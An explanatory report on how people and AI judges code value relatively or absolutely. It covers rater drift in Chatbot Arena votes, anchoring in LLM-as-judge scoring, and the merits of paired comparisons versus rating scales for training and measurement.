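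Rescaling helps a learner choose correctly when values differ only slightly. A is worth 5 points more than B, and C is worth 0.5 points more than D. Suppose a learner's chance of choosing the better symbol is a logistic function of the difference in value. If it chooses A over B 80% of the time, then with the same sensitivity it would choose C over D only 53% of the time. Anlló and colleagues' participants chose the better symbol about 80% of the time in both pairs, as a learner would if it stretched the small difference to the size of the large one. Rescaling does no harm as long as options are compared only within their original pairs.

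### Two codes at once

Most people seem to use a mixture of absolute and relative coding. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn about pairs of symbols that won or lost either €1 or 10 cents. When tested, people chose the better symbol from the 10-cent winning pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices that included it. They chose the worse symbol from the €1 winning pair, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41%. But they also learned slightly better when the stakes were high, which wouldn't have happened if they had fully rescaled the values within each pair.

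Bavard and colleagues could reproduce both results with a hybrid model:

value of an outcome = ω × relative value + (1 − ω) × absolute value

Here ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. A purely absolute model overestimated the effect of the stakes, and a purely relative one underestimated it.

A person who gives nearly three-quarters of the weight to absolute value can still prefer a symbol that pays less on average. Measured in euros, the worse €1 symbol has an absolute value of 0.25 and a relative value of 0.25, so its combined value is 0.25 whatever the weight ω on relative value. The better 10-cent symbol has an absolute value of 0.075 and a relative value of 0.75, so its combined value exceeds 0.25 once ω is greater than about 0.26.

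Relative coding became stronger as learning went on and when people saw the outcomes of both options. It was also stronger in people who could explain how the task was organised, so it does not seem to come from inattention. People still kept some absolute information, since in Palminteri and colleagues' final test they preferred the best winning symbol to the best losing one, although they had chosen each about equally often during learning.

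Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, model the balance between relative and absolute value for each person. They tested 50 people with symbols whose payments varied around an average. One symbol averaged 18 points and was the better of its pair, while another averaged 21 and was the worse of its pair. In their model, the relative part rescales each outcome to the range seen on that trial, and the absolute part rescales it to the range seen in the whole experiment. So even the "absolute" part depends on a context, though a wider one, and could mislead someone who carried the values over to an experiment with larger payments.

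### Ranking across contexts

A learner's choices within the original pairs may not reveal whether it codes values absolutely or relatively. Hayes and Touchard ran another experiment, with 83 people, that had no transfer test, so they could not estimate the balance between the two codes from its data. They assumed purely absolute coding, and their conclusions were the same when they assumed purely relative coding. A learner can therefore do well on every pair it was trained on and still fail when choosing between options from different pairs.

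The underlying problem is that comparisons made within separate contexts do not rank items across those contexts. If all we know is that A beats B and C beats D, six orders of the four items are possible:

- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
- A, C, D, B
- C, A, B, D
- C, A, D, B
- C, D, A, B

C is above B in five of the six. If all six are equally likely and nothing else is known, the relative learner is sensible to choose C over B. In the experiments, that choice was a mistake because people had seen the payments and could have used them. A learner that receives only the comparisons doesn't have that information. This happens, for example, when people compare a language model's answers only with other answers to the same prompt.

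Comparing items across contexts can recover some of the missing information. Suppose a person prefers A to B in one context and C to D in another, which leaves six possible orders for the four items. If they also prefer B to C, the order must be A, B, C, D. If they prefer C to B, only that order is ruled out and five remain. Absolute ratings could place all four items on one scale, but only if the person used the scale the same way for both pairs.

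## Whether people can give a stable absolute rating

Psychologists have doubted since at least the 1940s that people use a rating scale the same way from one set of items to the next. Their theories differ mainly over what people compare each item with.

### The average, the range and the rank

Harry Helson proposed in *Adaptation-level as a basis for a quantitative theory of frames of reference* (1948) that people judge an item against an *adaptation level*, the average of the similar things they have experienced. Suppose a rater has been reading answers whose true quality is 30, 40 and 50 points out of 100. The rater's adaptation level is 40, so a 50-point answer seems good. After some months of reading answers of 50, 60 and 70 points, the level rises to 60, and the same 50-point answer seems poor.

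In the simplest version of Helson's theory, a rater judges each item by how far it deviates from an average. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the rater's judgments average out to neutral however good the items become. In effect, the rater subtracts a baseline before giving the score, but this baseline is averaged over everything they have read rather than over one learner's answers.

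Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*, from the 1960s, replaces the average with two other comparisons. One is how far up the item lies between the worst and the best of the set, and the other is how many items in the set it beats. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* gives the formula, which in words is:

judgment = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

F = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1), counting ranks from the worst

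The weight w lies between 0 and 1. R alone would be the range adaptation of the previous section. In this example, the rater gives R and F equal weight and judges the same 60-point answer in two different sets:

| Set of answers | Average | R | F | Judgment | On a scale from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 45, 55, **60**, 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 0, 5, **60**, 65, 70, 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

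The two sets have the same average, so adaptation-level theory predicts the same judgment in both. Many experiments have held the average constant while changing the ranks, and found that rank affects judgments. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) extended the theory beyond tones and line lengths to ratings of hypothetical students, whose exam scores the raters could see.

The rank half of the formula implies that people tend to use each category about equally often. This could explain a result that *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found with several kinds of material. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, and when unethical requests became rare, people began to see innocuous ones as unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it. *The effect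 of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour result and found that range-frequency theory could predict its size and timing, although so could a rival theory. It is unclear how general the effect is, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a conference paper on people and AI models, cites findings that it depends on social context. But if it applies to people who rate a learner, then once bad answers became rare, they would start to count mediocre ones as bad, and telling them to keep their standards fixed may not be enough to prevent this.

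### The item just before

Psychologists have used a task called *absolute identification* to study the most extreme possibility, that people compare each item only with the one before it. Participants hear one of, say, ten tones of different pitch, give its number from 1 to 10, and then learn the right answer. They can easily tell two neighbouring tones apart when they hear only those two. But as the number of tones grows, their performance levels off at the equivalent of naming about five tones perfectly, or about three levels when the task is to judge the saltiness of a solution. Spreading the tones further apart hardly helps.

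*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) proposes that people do this task without using any lasting memory of how the tones sound. On this account, they notice the difference between the current tone and the previous one, and add it to the correct answer for the previous tone. For example, if the previous item was a 4 and the current one is three units higher, the answer is 7 (Stewart, 2007, *Absolute Identification Is Relative*).

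The model adds a flaw in memory, because people mix the current difference with traces of earlier ones. With only one earlier difference, and leaving out random noise:

answer = last correct answer + current difference + a × previous difference

Suppose a is 0.2 and the items are 2, 6 and 5. The third item differs from the second by −1, and the second differs from the first by +4, so the person rates the third item 6 − 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8 instead of 5. The rating has moved towards the previous item, 6, and away from the one before it, 2. Both biases appear regularly in experiments, and other models had trouble explaining them together.

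Stewart and colleagues describe two experiments suggesting that people judge an item by comparing it with the previous one, rather than making an absolute judgment that the previous item biases. In one, participants identified eight levels of loudness, and each sound was either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound influenced the answer less. If that influence were only a bias, accuracy should have improved, but it fell. In the other, participants sorted tones into low and high, which would have been trivial for anyone who could remember the boundary between the two categories. They were accurate only when comparing a tone with the previous one was enough to determine its category, for example when it was lower than a tone they already knew to be low.

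The main objection is that people do remember something about absolute size, and Stewart and colleagues present the evidence themselves. In experiments by Ward and Lockhead (1970) and Ward (1987), the whole set of sounds was louder on some days than on others. Each day, people's judgments were biased towards the numbers they had used for those loudnesses the day before, which could not have happened if they remembered only the previous sound. Stewart and colleagues reply that this memory may be too vague for the task, or that people may have it but for some reason not use it.

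Unevenly spaced items cause another difficulty, because "three units higher" no longer means the same thing everywhere on the scale. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews accept that people then need long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out, but argue that this could be knowledge of differences rather than of the sizes themselves. The remaining disagreement between the two sides is partly about what to call this memory.

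Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the proposed process directly by asking people to report the size of the jump from one line to the next. People did this badly, and the lines for which they judged jumps best were not the lines they identified best. When people instead had to find the matching line in a display of all eight, their errors followed much the same pattern as in absolute identification. Guest and colleagues conclude that people compare an item with remembered examples. This evidence is not decisive, because people might still use differences that they cannot report well. Guest and colleagues call the question contentious and see slightly more evidence for some absolute memory than against it.

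As with the people who learned about pairs of symbols, the answer is therefore probably a mixture. Raters probably have a vague long-term standard and compare each item much more sharply with recent ones. People rating a robot or a chatbot may depend on recent items differently, since nobody tells them the correct score after each rating. They have only their own last score to build on, and an error in it could carry over to the next.

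### Votes on unchanged language models

Laboratory sessions rarely last more than a few days, but developers collect ratings for months or years. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on that timescale. It uses the voting records of Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous language models. The visitor can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and then sees the models' names.

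Many of the models on the site never changed. Some were dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and others had published weights. Chen and colleagues took the 1,260,967 votes between two such models from May 2023 to August 2024, and compared the votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times.

In their analysis, a visitor chooses "both are bad" if the better of the two answers falls below the visitor's threshold. Suppose the answers seem worth 5 and 6. A visitor with a threshold of 5.5 votes for the second answer, and one with a threshold of 6.5 rejects both, although the two visitors agree about which answer is better. A rising threshold should therefore produce more rejections without changing which model tends to win. It did so almost exactly in 2024:

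| Outcome for the same pair of models | Change per month, whole period (percentage points) | Change per month, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Vote for one answer | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes for one answer | +0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", so a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month is large. Voters compared fourteen pairs at least 50 times in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

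The stronger model's share of votes was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then levelled off. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes from 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes. Over that period, the stronger model's share is uncertain by about 2 points either way, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

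Individual voters became harsher over time, so the rise in rejections did not come only from a change in who voted. Among the 24,508 voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. In the few cases where the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is much less certain. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Their chance of rejecting both answers from a given pair was 1.25 points higher for each month later that they cast their first recorded vote.

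Seeing a strong model did not make people harsher in the next vote. For every 100 points by which the better model in the previous round was stronger, rejections fell by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When each voter is compared only with themselves, the fall is 0.25 points, so people were slightly milder after seeing a strong model. A bias towards the previous item, as found in absolute identification, would have the same effect, but the fall is too small to support a strong conclusion. The slow rise fits Helson's idea that people judge against a standard pooled from long experience, because one more good answer would barely change that standard.

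Across the site as a whole, visitors also became no easier to satisfy as the models got much better, much as adaptation-level theory predicts. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of all votes at the end of the period, compared with 19.4% at the beginning.

### What else could have changed

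The Arena's visitors weren't assigned to see better or worse AI, so Chen and colleagues had to rule out other explanations for the trend one at a time. People might have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts left a rise of 1.63 points a month, and simple one-turn English prompts showed a rise of 1.30. Companies might have run a supposedly fixed model with new settings, but models whose answers stayed the same length still showed a rise of 1.16. Accounting for changes to the website didn't remove the trend either. The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in 27.

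Prompts are the weakest point, because the records contain no text. Chen and colleagues calculate that, under common assumptions, unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the result. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because all the recorded features together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair.

The records also identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be an office or a family, and someone who changes networks is counted as a new voter. They don't show which other AI systems a voter had used. The average quality of the models on the site rose in almost a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grew steadily over those months. All the votes are from 2023 and 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since.

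"Both are bad" is also not an absolute rating in this report's sense, because the visitor sees two answers. But unlike choosing between the two, calling both bad requires a standard from outside the pair.

Voters may have raised their threshold, or they may have looked more closely and noticed faults they used to miss. Votes alone don't show which happened, but a developer would want to treat the two cases differently. If voters got better at spotting errors, their later verdicts contain more information about the answer and should get more weight. If only their threshold rose, the later verdicts are just as informative but reflect a stricter standard.

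### Training on ratings from different months

Chen and colleagues point out that a label such as "acceptable" did not mean the same in 2024 as in 2023. They did not train a model on the votes, so any effect on a learner is inferred.

Suppose raters accept 80% of the answers a chatbot gives in a certain style in January. If their standard rises as fast as the Arena's did, they will accept only about 70% of identical answers in July. If the developers pool the ratings and keep collecting more, the average score for that style will keep falling even though the answers haven't changed.

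If ratings fell equally for every kind of answer, this would do little harm, because training depends on which answers score higher than others. But a chatbot's behaviour changes between rounds of training, so raters judge different behaviour at different times. If they judged style P in January and an equally good style Q in July, the pooled data would put P at 80% and Q at 70%. A reward model trained on this data would push the chatbot from Q back to P, even though no rater preferred P.

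If raters can only give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, a learner that makes an answer less likely after a thumbs-down isn't unlearning something the rater approves of. On a longer scale, it could be. A rater who gave an answer 6 out of 7 last winter might now give it 5 and still mean "good", and a learner whose baseline is still 6 would then make the answer less likely. Taking the baseline from the same month's ratings would largely cancel this drift. The Arena's flat 2024 ranking suggests that having raters choose between two answers shown together also avoids the problem.

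Ratings can also drift upwards. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where the average feedback score rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work. With this kind of drift, old behaviour would be rated lower than new behaviour of the same quality.

### AI judges that see earlier scores

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, partly because a program can apply the same instructions every time. But these judges' scores also depend on what else is in their input. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests them for *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. In the classic demonstration with people, participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who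 saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also labeled the text a revision and included the attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, and one Llama model's scores hardly changed.

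Neither warning the judge to ignore the extra information nor asking it to reason step by step removed the shift, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested these remedies on scores for only one model and task. In a few models examined more closely, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its size. Every earlier score was a failing score, so the experiment does not show whether a high one would have raised the ratings. Some of the drop may also have come from the label "revision" or the attempt number.

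Earlier scores can also make a judge's scale more orderly. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models to rate how winning or losing various sums of money would feel, from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the rating grows as a power of the sum. For the two models that they tested most fully, the fitted powers imply the following:

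| What the model could see | Increase in the rating when the sum doubles |
|---|---|
| One outcome by itself | 12–15% |
| One outcome and its own earlier ratings | 27–47% |
| All the outcomes together | 83–97% |

A model shown one outcome at a time used most of the scale on small sums, leaving little room for large ones. When it was shown other outcomes as well, it spread its ratings out. Pooling the two sets of ratings would mix different scales, though neither set is wrong, since there is no correct number for how a £5 win feels.

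Such cues can also affect comparisons by AI judges. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three recent systems that return a choice or a score without writing any text. They told each system that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one joke and 20% the other, and asked it to judge only the jokes. When they swapped the percentages, Perplexity Decider changed its choice for 40% of the pairs. Changing the format of the rating scale shifted the systems' scores but often left the ranking of the texts unchanged, much as on the Arena.

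An AI judge has an advantage over a person here, because developers can delete the earlier scores from its prompt but cannot make a person forget last year's chatbots.

### What reference items can repair

For human raters, developers can instead measure the drift and subtract it. The Arena happened to allow this because new voters kept judging models that had not changed. Chen and colleagues separately tracked the eighteen of these models that had enough votes, and rejections rose significantly for seventeen of them. Anyone tracking the models individually would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

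For each model, Chen and colleagues then estimated each month's general shift from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the model's results. Suppose rejections for one model's pairs rise from 12% to 20% over five months, while rejections for all the other unchanged pairs rise by 7 points. Only 1 point of the 8-point rise could then be specific to the model. Across the eighteen models, this correction cut the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month.

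A team that collects ratings of its own chatbot could do the same by mixing some old answers into each month's batch. Chen and colleagues recommend fixed prompts with fixed answers, which would also rule out changes in what people ask. They also suggest asking raters which answer in each pair is better and whether each one is acceptable.

Subtracting one number per month works only if the standard moves by the same amount for good and bad items. This was nearly true on the Arena, where rejections rose by 1.63 to 1.76 points a month for weak, middling and strong pairs. Range-frequency theory suggests it may not hold elsewhere, because many new answers near the top of the range would push down the ranks of the items below them but not the rank of an item that is still the best. A set of reference items ranging from poor to excellent would reveal such a change, but a single item would not.

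Reference items also don't correct for a rater whose standard shifts differently from everyone else's, unless that rater judges them too. The wording of the scale may help, as Chen and colleagues cite work on rating systems in which redefining each level can counter drift. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention evidence that seeing earlier scores can help people calibrate when individual ratings are very noisy, but those scores have to be informative, unlike the random ones in their own experiment.

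Developers may not want to remove all the drift. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, an answer that was good enough then may really not be good enough now, and a correction based on old answers would hide this. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms report both the raw and corrected figures. A learner trained on a single reward can use both only if developers decide how much weight to give each.

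## Ratings against paired comparisons as measuring instruments

Drifting standards are a problem for anyone who uses ratings as measurements, including examiners who mark essays and psychologists who study attitudes. In *psychometrics*, the study of how to measure abilities, opinions and other things that cannot be observed directly, the main alternative to a rating scale is to collect many paired comparisons and calculate a scale from them. Researchers have tried both methods on school essays, legal documents, photographs and recordings of interpreters, and comparisons did better on some and ratings on others.

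### From choices to a scale

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the *law of comparative judgment* in 1927. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve around a typical value. When people compare A with B, they choose whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the typical values are far apart, A nearly always wins. If they are close, chance variation often reverses the result. The simplest version of the law assumes that all impressions vary independently and by the same amount:

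P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / s)

Here a and b are the typical impressions, s is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a distance into a probability. Reading the formula backwards turns choices into distances:

| How often A beats B | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | 0.5 × s |
| 84% | 1 × s |
| 98% | 2 × s |

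The Bradley-Terry model usually gives nearly the same scale and is easier to calculate with.

Judges don't have to compare every pair. Suppose they prefer essay A to essay B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, but never see A and C together. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so two odds of 3 to 1 imply that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The three scores are 1.1, 0 and −1.1, because the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. A hundred essays form 4,950 pairs, but *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) suggests that about 1,000 comparisons are enough. It recommends sharing these among several judges, since experts value different things in an essay.

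Thurstone is also associated with the psychological claim that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they judge one thing by itself. Jones and Davies give the example of weights, where people disagree about how heavy an object is but agree about which of two is heavier. What holds for weights may not hold for essays. The formula doesn't depend on this claim and can't prove it. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, point out that the method was spreading to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research on it.

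### The faults of rating scales

Rensis Likert introduced his rating method in 1932 for questionnaires in which people say how much they agree with a statement. Researchers now use "Likert rating" loosely for almost any numbered scale. Such ratings have several well-known faults besides drift.

Raters differ in severity. If a strict marker gives essay P a 5 and a lenient marker gives essay Q a 6, Q gets the higher mark even if both markers would have preferred P. Raters also use the scale differently. Some favour the extremes, but many avoid them, which psychologists call *central tendency*. Someone who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale has fewer marks for distinguishing good work from excellent work.

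Examiners often try to control these differences with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points or described levels for each. Rubrics are prone to a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. A marker who finds an essay's argument weak may also mark down its grammar, so the separate marks contain less information than they seem to.

Another objection is mathematical. *Ratings are overrated!* (2015) argues that the numbers on a rating scale only show order, so nobody knows whether the step from "fairly" to "extremely" is as large as the step from "moderately" to "fairly". On this view, even averaging ratings is an error. If a researcher has only ratings, the paper recommends converting each person's ratings into a ranking and never comparing ratings between people. The objection is correct in principle, but its practical importance varies.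 The paper itself cites a dataset in which correlations were much the same whether the researcher treated ratings as numbers or as ranks.

Comparisons remove the effect of severity, because the same judge assesses both items in a pair, and they prevent judges from defaulting to the middle of a scale. They don't remove the halo effect, because a judge who just has to say which essay is better reports only an overall impression. That suits an examiner who wants to measure overall quality, but not one who wants to know whether the grammar was good.

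### How reliable is the resulting scale?

Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of comparative judgement in schools, claimed in 2012 that it was more reliable than marking with rubrics. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's (2012) *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays, and the resulting rank order had a reliability of 0.97 out of a possible 1.

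The usual statistic for this is *scale separation reliability* (SSR), the share of the variation in the scores that is not due to error:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the essays' scores have a variance of 2.25 and their squared standard errors average 0.45, the scale separation reliability (SSR) is (2.25 − 0.45) / 2.25 = 0.8. The standard error of an essay's score is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) over its comparisons, where p is the essay's chance of winning each one. Fifteen comparisons with equally good essays give a standard error of 0.52. Fifteen comparisons that the essay had a 91% chance of winning give 0.90, because a predictable result adds little information.

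Software can therefore choose close pairs as the scores emerge. Whitehouse and Pollitt used this method, called *adaptive* comparative judgement. But early scores are partly luck. If all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random, some essays will still win their first comparisons, and the software will pair them with other early winners. Beating a highly rated essay earns a higher score, so the scores spread out even though the essays don't differ in quality. The standard errors stay small because the pairs look close, so the SSR formula counts much of the spread as real.

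Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, identified this problem in 2015. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), consider Pollitt's claim too optimistic because it came from a study that combined adaptive pairing with SSR. Even a sympathetic history of the method, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, accepts that the adaptive part of the algorithm was at fault. So the figure of 0.97 is probably too high, though the essays may still have been ranked well.

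Jones and Davies advise choosing pairs at random. They also prefer a more direct check: randomly split the judges into two groups, calculate a scale from each group's choices and correlate the two scales. A high correlation means that a new set of similar judges would probably produce a similar scale. The scale still may not measure quality, since both groups could be rewarding neat handwriting.

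Estimates of how many comparisons each item needs range from about 10 to 41:

- Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, cite an analysis of 49 assessments in which an SSR of 0.70 took 12 comparisons per item on average and 0.80 took 17.
- Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined 101 datasets and found ten for every item generally sufficient. They also concluded that SSR is a good stand-in for agreement between groups of judges, if researchers require 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.
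- Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41.

The last figure, 41, is the number of comparisons per item needed before researchers can trust the SSR not to overstate reliability. Crompvoets and colleagues found it by simulating judgments of items whose true scores they knew. It comes from their hardest case, 20 items of very similar quality. With 100 items that differed more, 18 comparisons per item were enough. A scale built from fewer may still be good, but researchers cannot use the SSR to confirm this. Writers also count comparisons differently. If 100 essays are judged in 1,000 comparisons, some writers count ten per essay, while others count twenty because each comparison involves two essays.

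### Lawyers with rubrics and lawyers with pairs

High reliability doesn't show which method gets closer to the truth, because there is usually no independent measure of quality to check against. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *JudgmentBench* by creating documents of different intended quality and testing which method recovered the intended order. They took 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for prospective jurors, from a collection of realistic legal work compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" documents. The prompt set the level on six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position.

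The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between methods. On one task, a lawyer scored a document of each level with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. On the next, the lawyer compared three such documents in pairs.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
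| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap in the first row is larger than it would be for a single lawyer, because the row pools about 17 lawyers' judgments for each pair of levels. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

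The study's main weakness is that the document intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons after Claude had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounted for about two-thirds of the excellent document's original advantage. Without the effect of length, it would have won about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, though Yang and colleagues did not test the rubric scores in the same way.

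This doesn't prove that the lawyers judged the documents by length alone. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker one may have improved it. But the lawyers took less than two minutes to compare two documents that could differ in length by hundreds of words, so some of them were probably skimming.

The intended levels are also not an independent standard of legal quality, because they come from prompts to a single model and all six qualities rose or fell together, whereas a human lawyer might be thorough but imprecise. An experienced attorney checked that the differences were realistic. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 choose between documents of neighbouring levels, and it preferred the better one in 69 and 67 cases out of 100. That check was itself a paired comparison, so it may have favoured levels that comparisons can detect. The rubrics were written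 to assess each task rather than these six qualities, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. The experiment is good evidence that these rubrics missed the differences between these documents, but weaker evidence that rubrics in general miss quality.

### When ratings do as well or better

The choice between ratings and comparisons may hardly matter for judgments that people can make at a glance. In *Why rate when you could compare* (2018), Clark, Howard and colleagues showed people photographs of 82 men with their faces blurred. Participants rated each man's strength from 1 to 7, and also said which of two men looked stronger. The scores from the two methods correlated at 0.96 among 56 students in a laboratory and at 0.97 among 96 people online. Both sets of scores also correlated with the men's measured grip strength, at 0.40 for ratings and 0.44 for comparisons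 in the laboratory.

Ratings had favourable conditions here. Everyone rated every photograph, so a severe rater lowered all the averages equally and didn't change the order, and averaging over dozens of people smoothed out much of the noise. Clark and colleagues still prefer comparisons. Participants took 0.64 seconds to make a comparison and 1.00 to give a rating, and comparisons from half as many participants tracked grip strength about as well as everyone's ratings did. Comparisons needed fewer participants partly because each one shows two photographs. Each participant gave 82 answers with either method, but saw each man twice in the comparisons and only once in the ratings.

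In spoken interpreting, rubrics clearly did better than paired comparisons. Twenty undergraduate and 20 postgraduate student interpreters assessed 40 recordings of people interpreting between English and Chinese. They first compared recordings in pairs, then three weeks later scored them from 1 to 8 for completeness, fluency and quality of language.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
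| Average correlation with exam marks | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between the two groups of students | 0.91 and 0.87 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Minutes per judgment | 5.9 and 7.4 | 3.5 and 4.8 |

(Where there are two figures, the first is for interpreting into Chinese and the second for interpreting into English.)

A likely reason is that a judge can glance back and forth between two essays but not between two recordings. By the end of the second recording, some students had lost their impression of the first. The rubric also produced three scores for each recording, while a comparison produced one choice, and it gave the students a shared idea of quality, which experts might already have had.

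The design favoured the rubric in other ways. The students always made the comparisons first, so they had practised on the recordings before using the rubric. The exam marks were scores rather than comparisons. Software timed the comparisons, while the students estimated their own scoring times. These points may reduce the rubric's advantage, but they don't make comparisons look better than ratings for this kind of material.

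### Rating against examples

*Benchmark rating* combines the two methods. The rater scores each item by comparing it with fixed examples whose scores are already known. Bouwer and colleagues tested it on 183 texts in which Belgian primary-school pupils explained to an alien what a school is. Two students rated every text against five examples worth 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, each with notes on its strengths and weaknesses. Two other groups of six students, one trained and one untrained, compared the texts in pairs, with about 15 comparisons for each text.

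The two benchmark raters' average scores had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the trained comparison group and 0.79 for the untrained one. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the trained group's scale, so the two methods measured much the same thing. Each student worked for about four hours with either method, so benchmark rating took about eight hours in total and each set of comparisons about 24.

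Benchmark raters still showed central tendency, bunching texts in the middle that the comparison judges spread out. The example worth 115 points scored higher than 90% of the texts when students rated against the examples, but higher than only 76% when they made comparisons. There were only two benchmark raters, so another pair might have agreed less well.

The time saved does not include the work of finding good examples, and each set of examples suits only one kind of writing task. Bouwer and colleagues describe a way to share this work. Judges first compare a sample of texts in pairs, researchers choose examples from the resulting scale, and individual teachers then rate new texts against them. Fixed examples should also slow the drift in raters' standards, because raters can look again at what a score of 100 means.

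Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, try another compromise for school exams in England. In "levels-only" marking, the marker decides which level of a rubric an essay has reached but not the exact mark within it. This is meant to save enough time for several people to mark each essay, so that one marker's severity matters less.

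### Questionnaires that force a choice

People who rate themselves on a personality questionnaire can easily fake their answers. A job applicant can strongly agree that they are hard-working, sociable and calm. Other people agree with almost any statement, or habitually choose the ends of the scale. In a *forced-choice* questionnaire, people instead choose which of two statements describes them better, such as "I finish what I start" or "I talk easily to strangers". The applicant can't claim both, so faking is harder if the two are equally flattering, and a habit of agreeing makes no difference.

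Psychologists call simple scores from such a questionnaire *ipsative* because they compare a person's traits only with each other. Suppose Ana's true levels of conscientiousness, sociability and calmness are 9, 7 and 5 out of 10, and Ben's are 5, 3 and 1. Both find the conscientious statements truest of themselves and the calm ones least true, so they make the same choices and get the same scores. An employer could not tell from the scores that Ana is higher on every trait. A learner that knows only which option was better in each pair lacks the same information.

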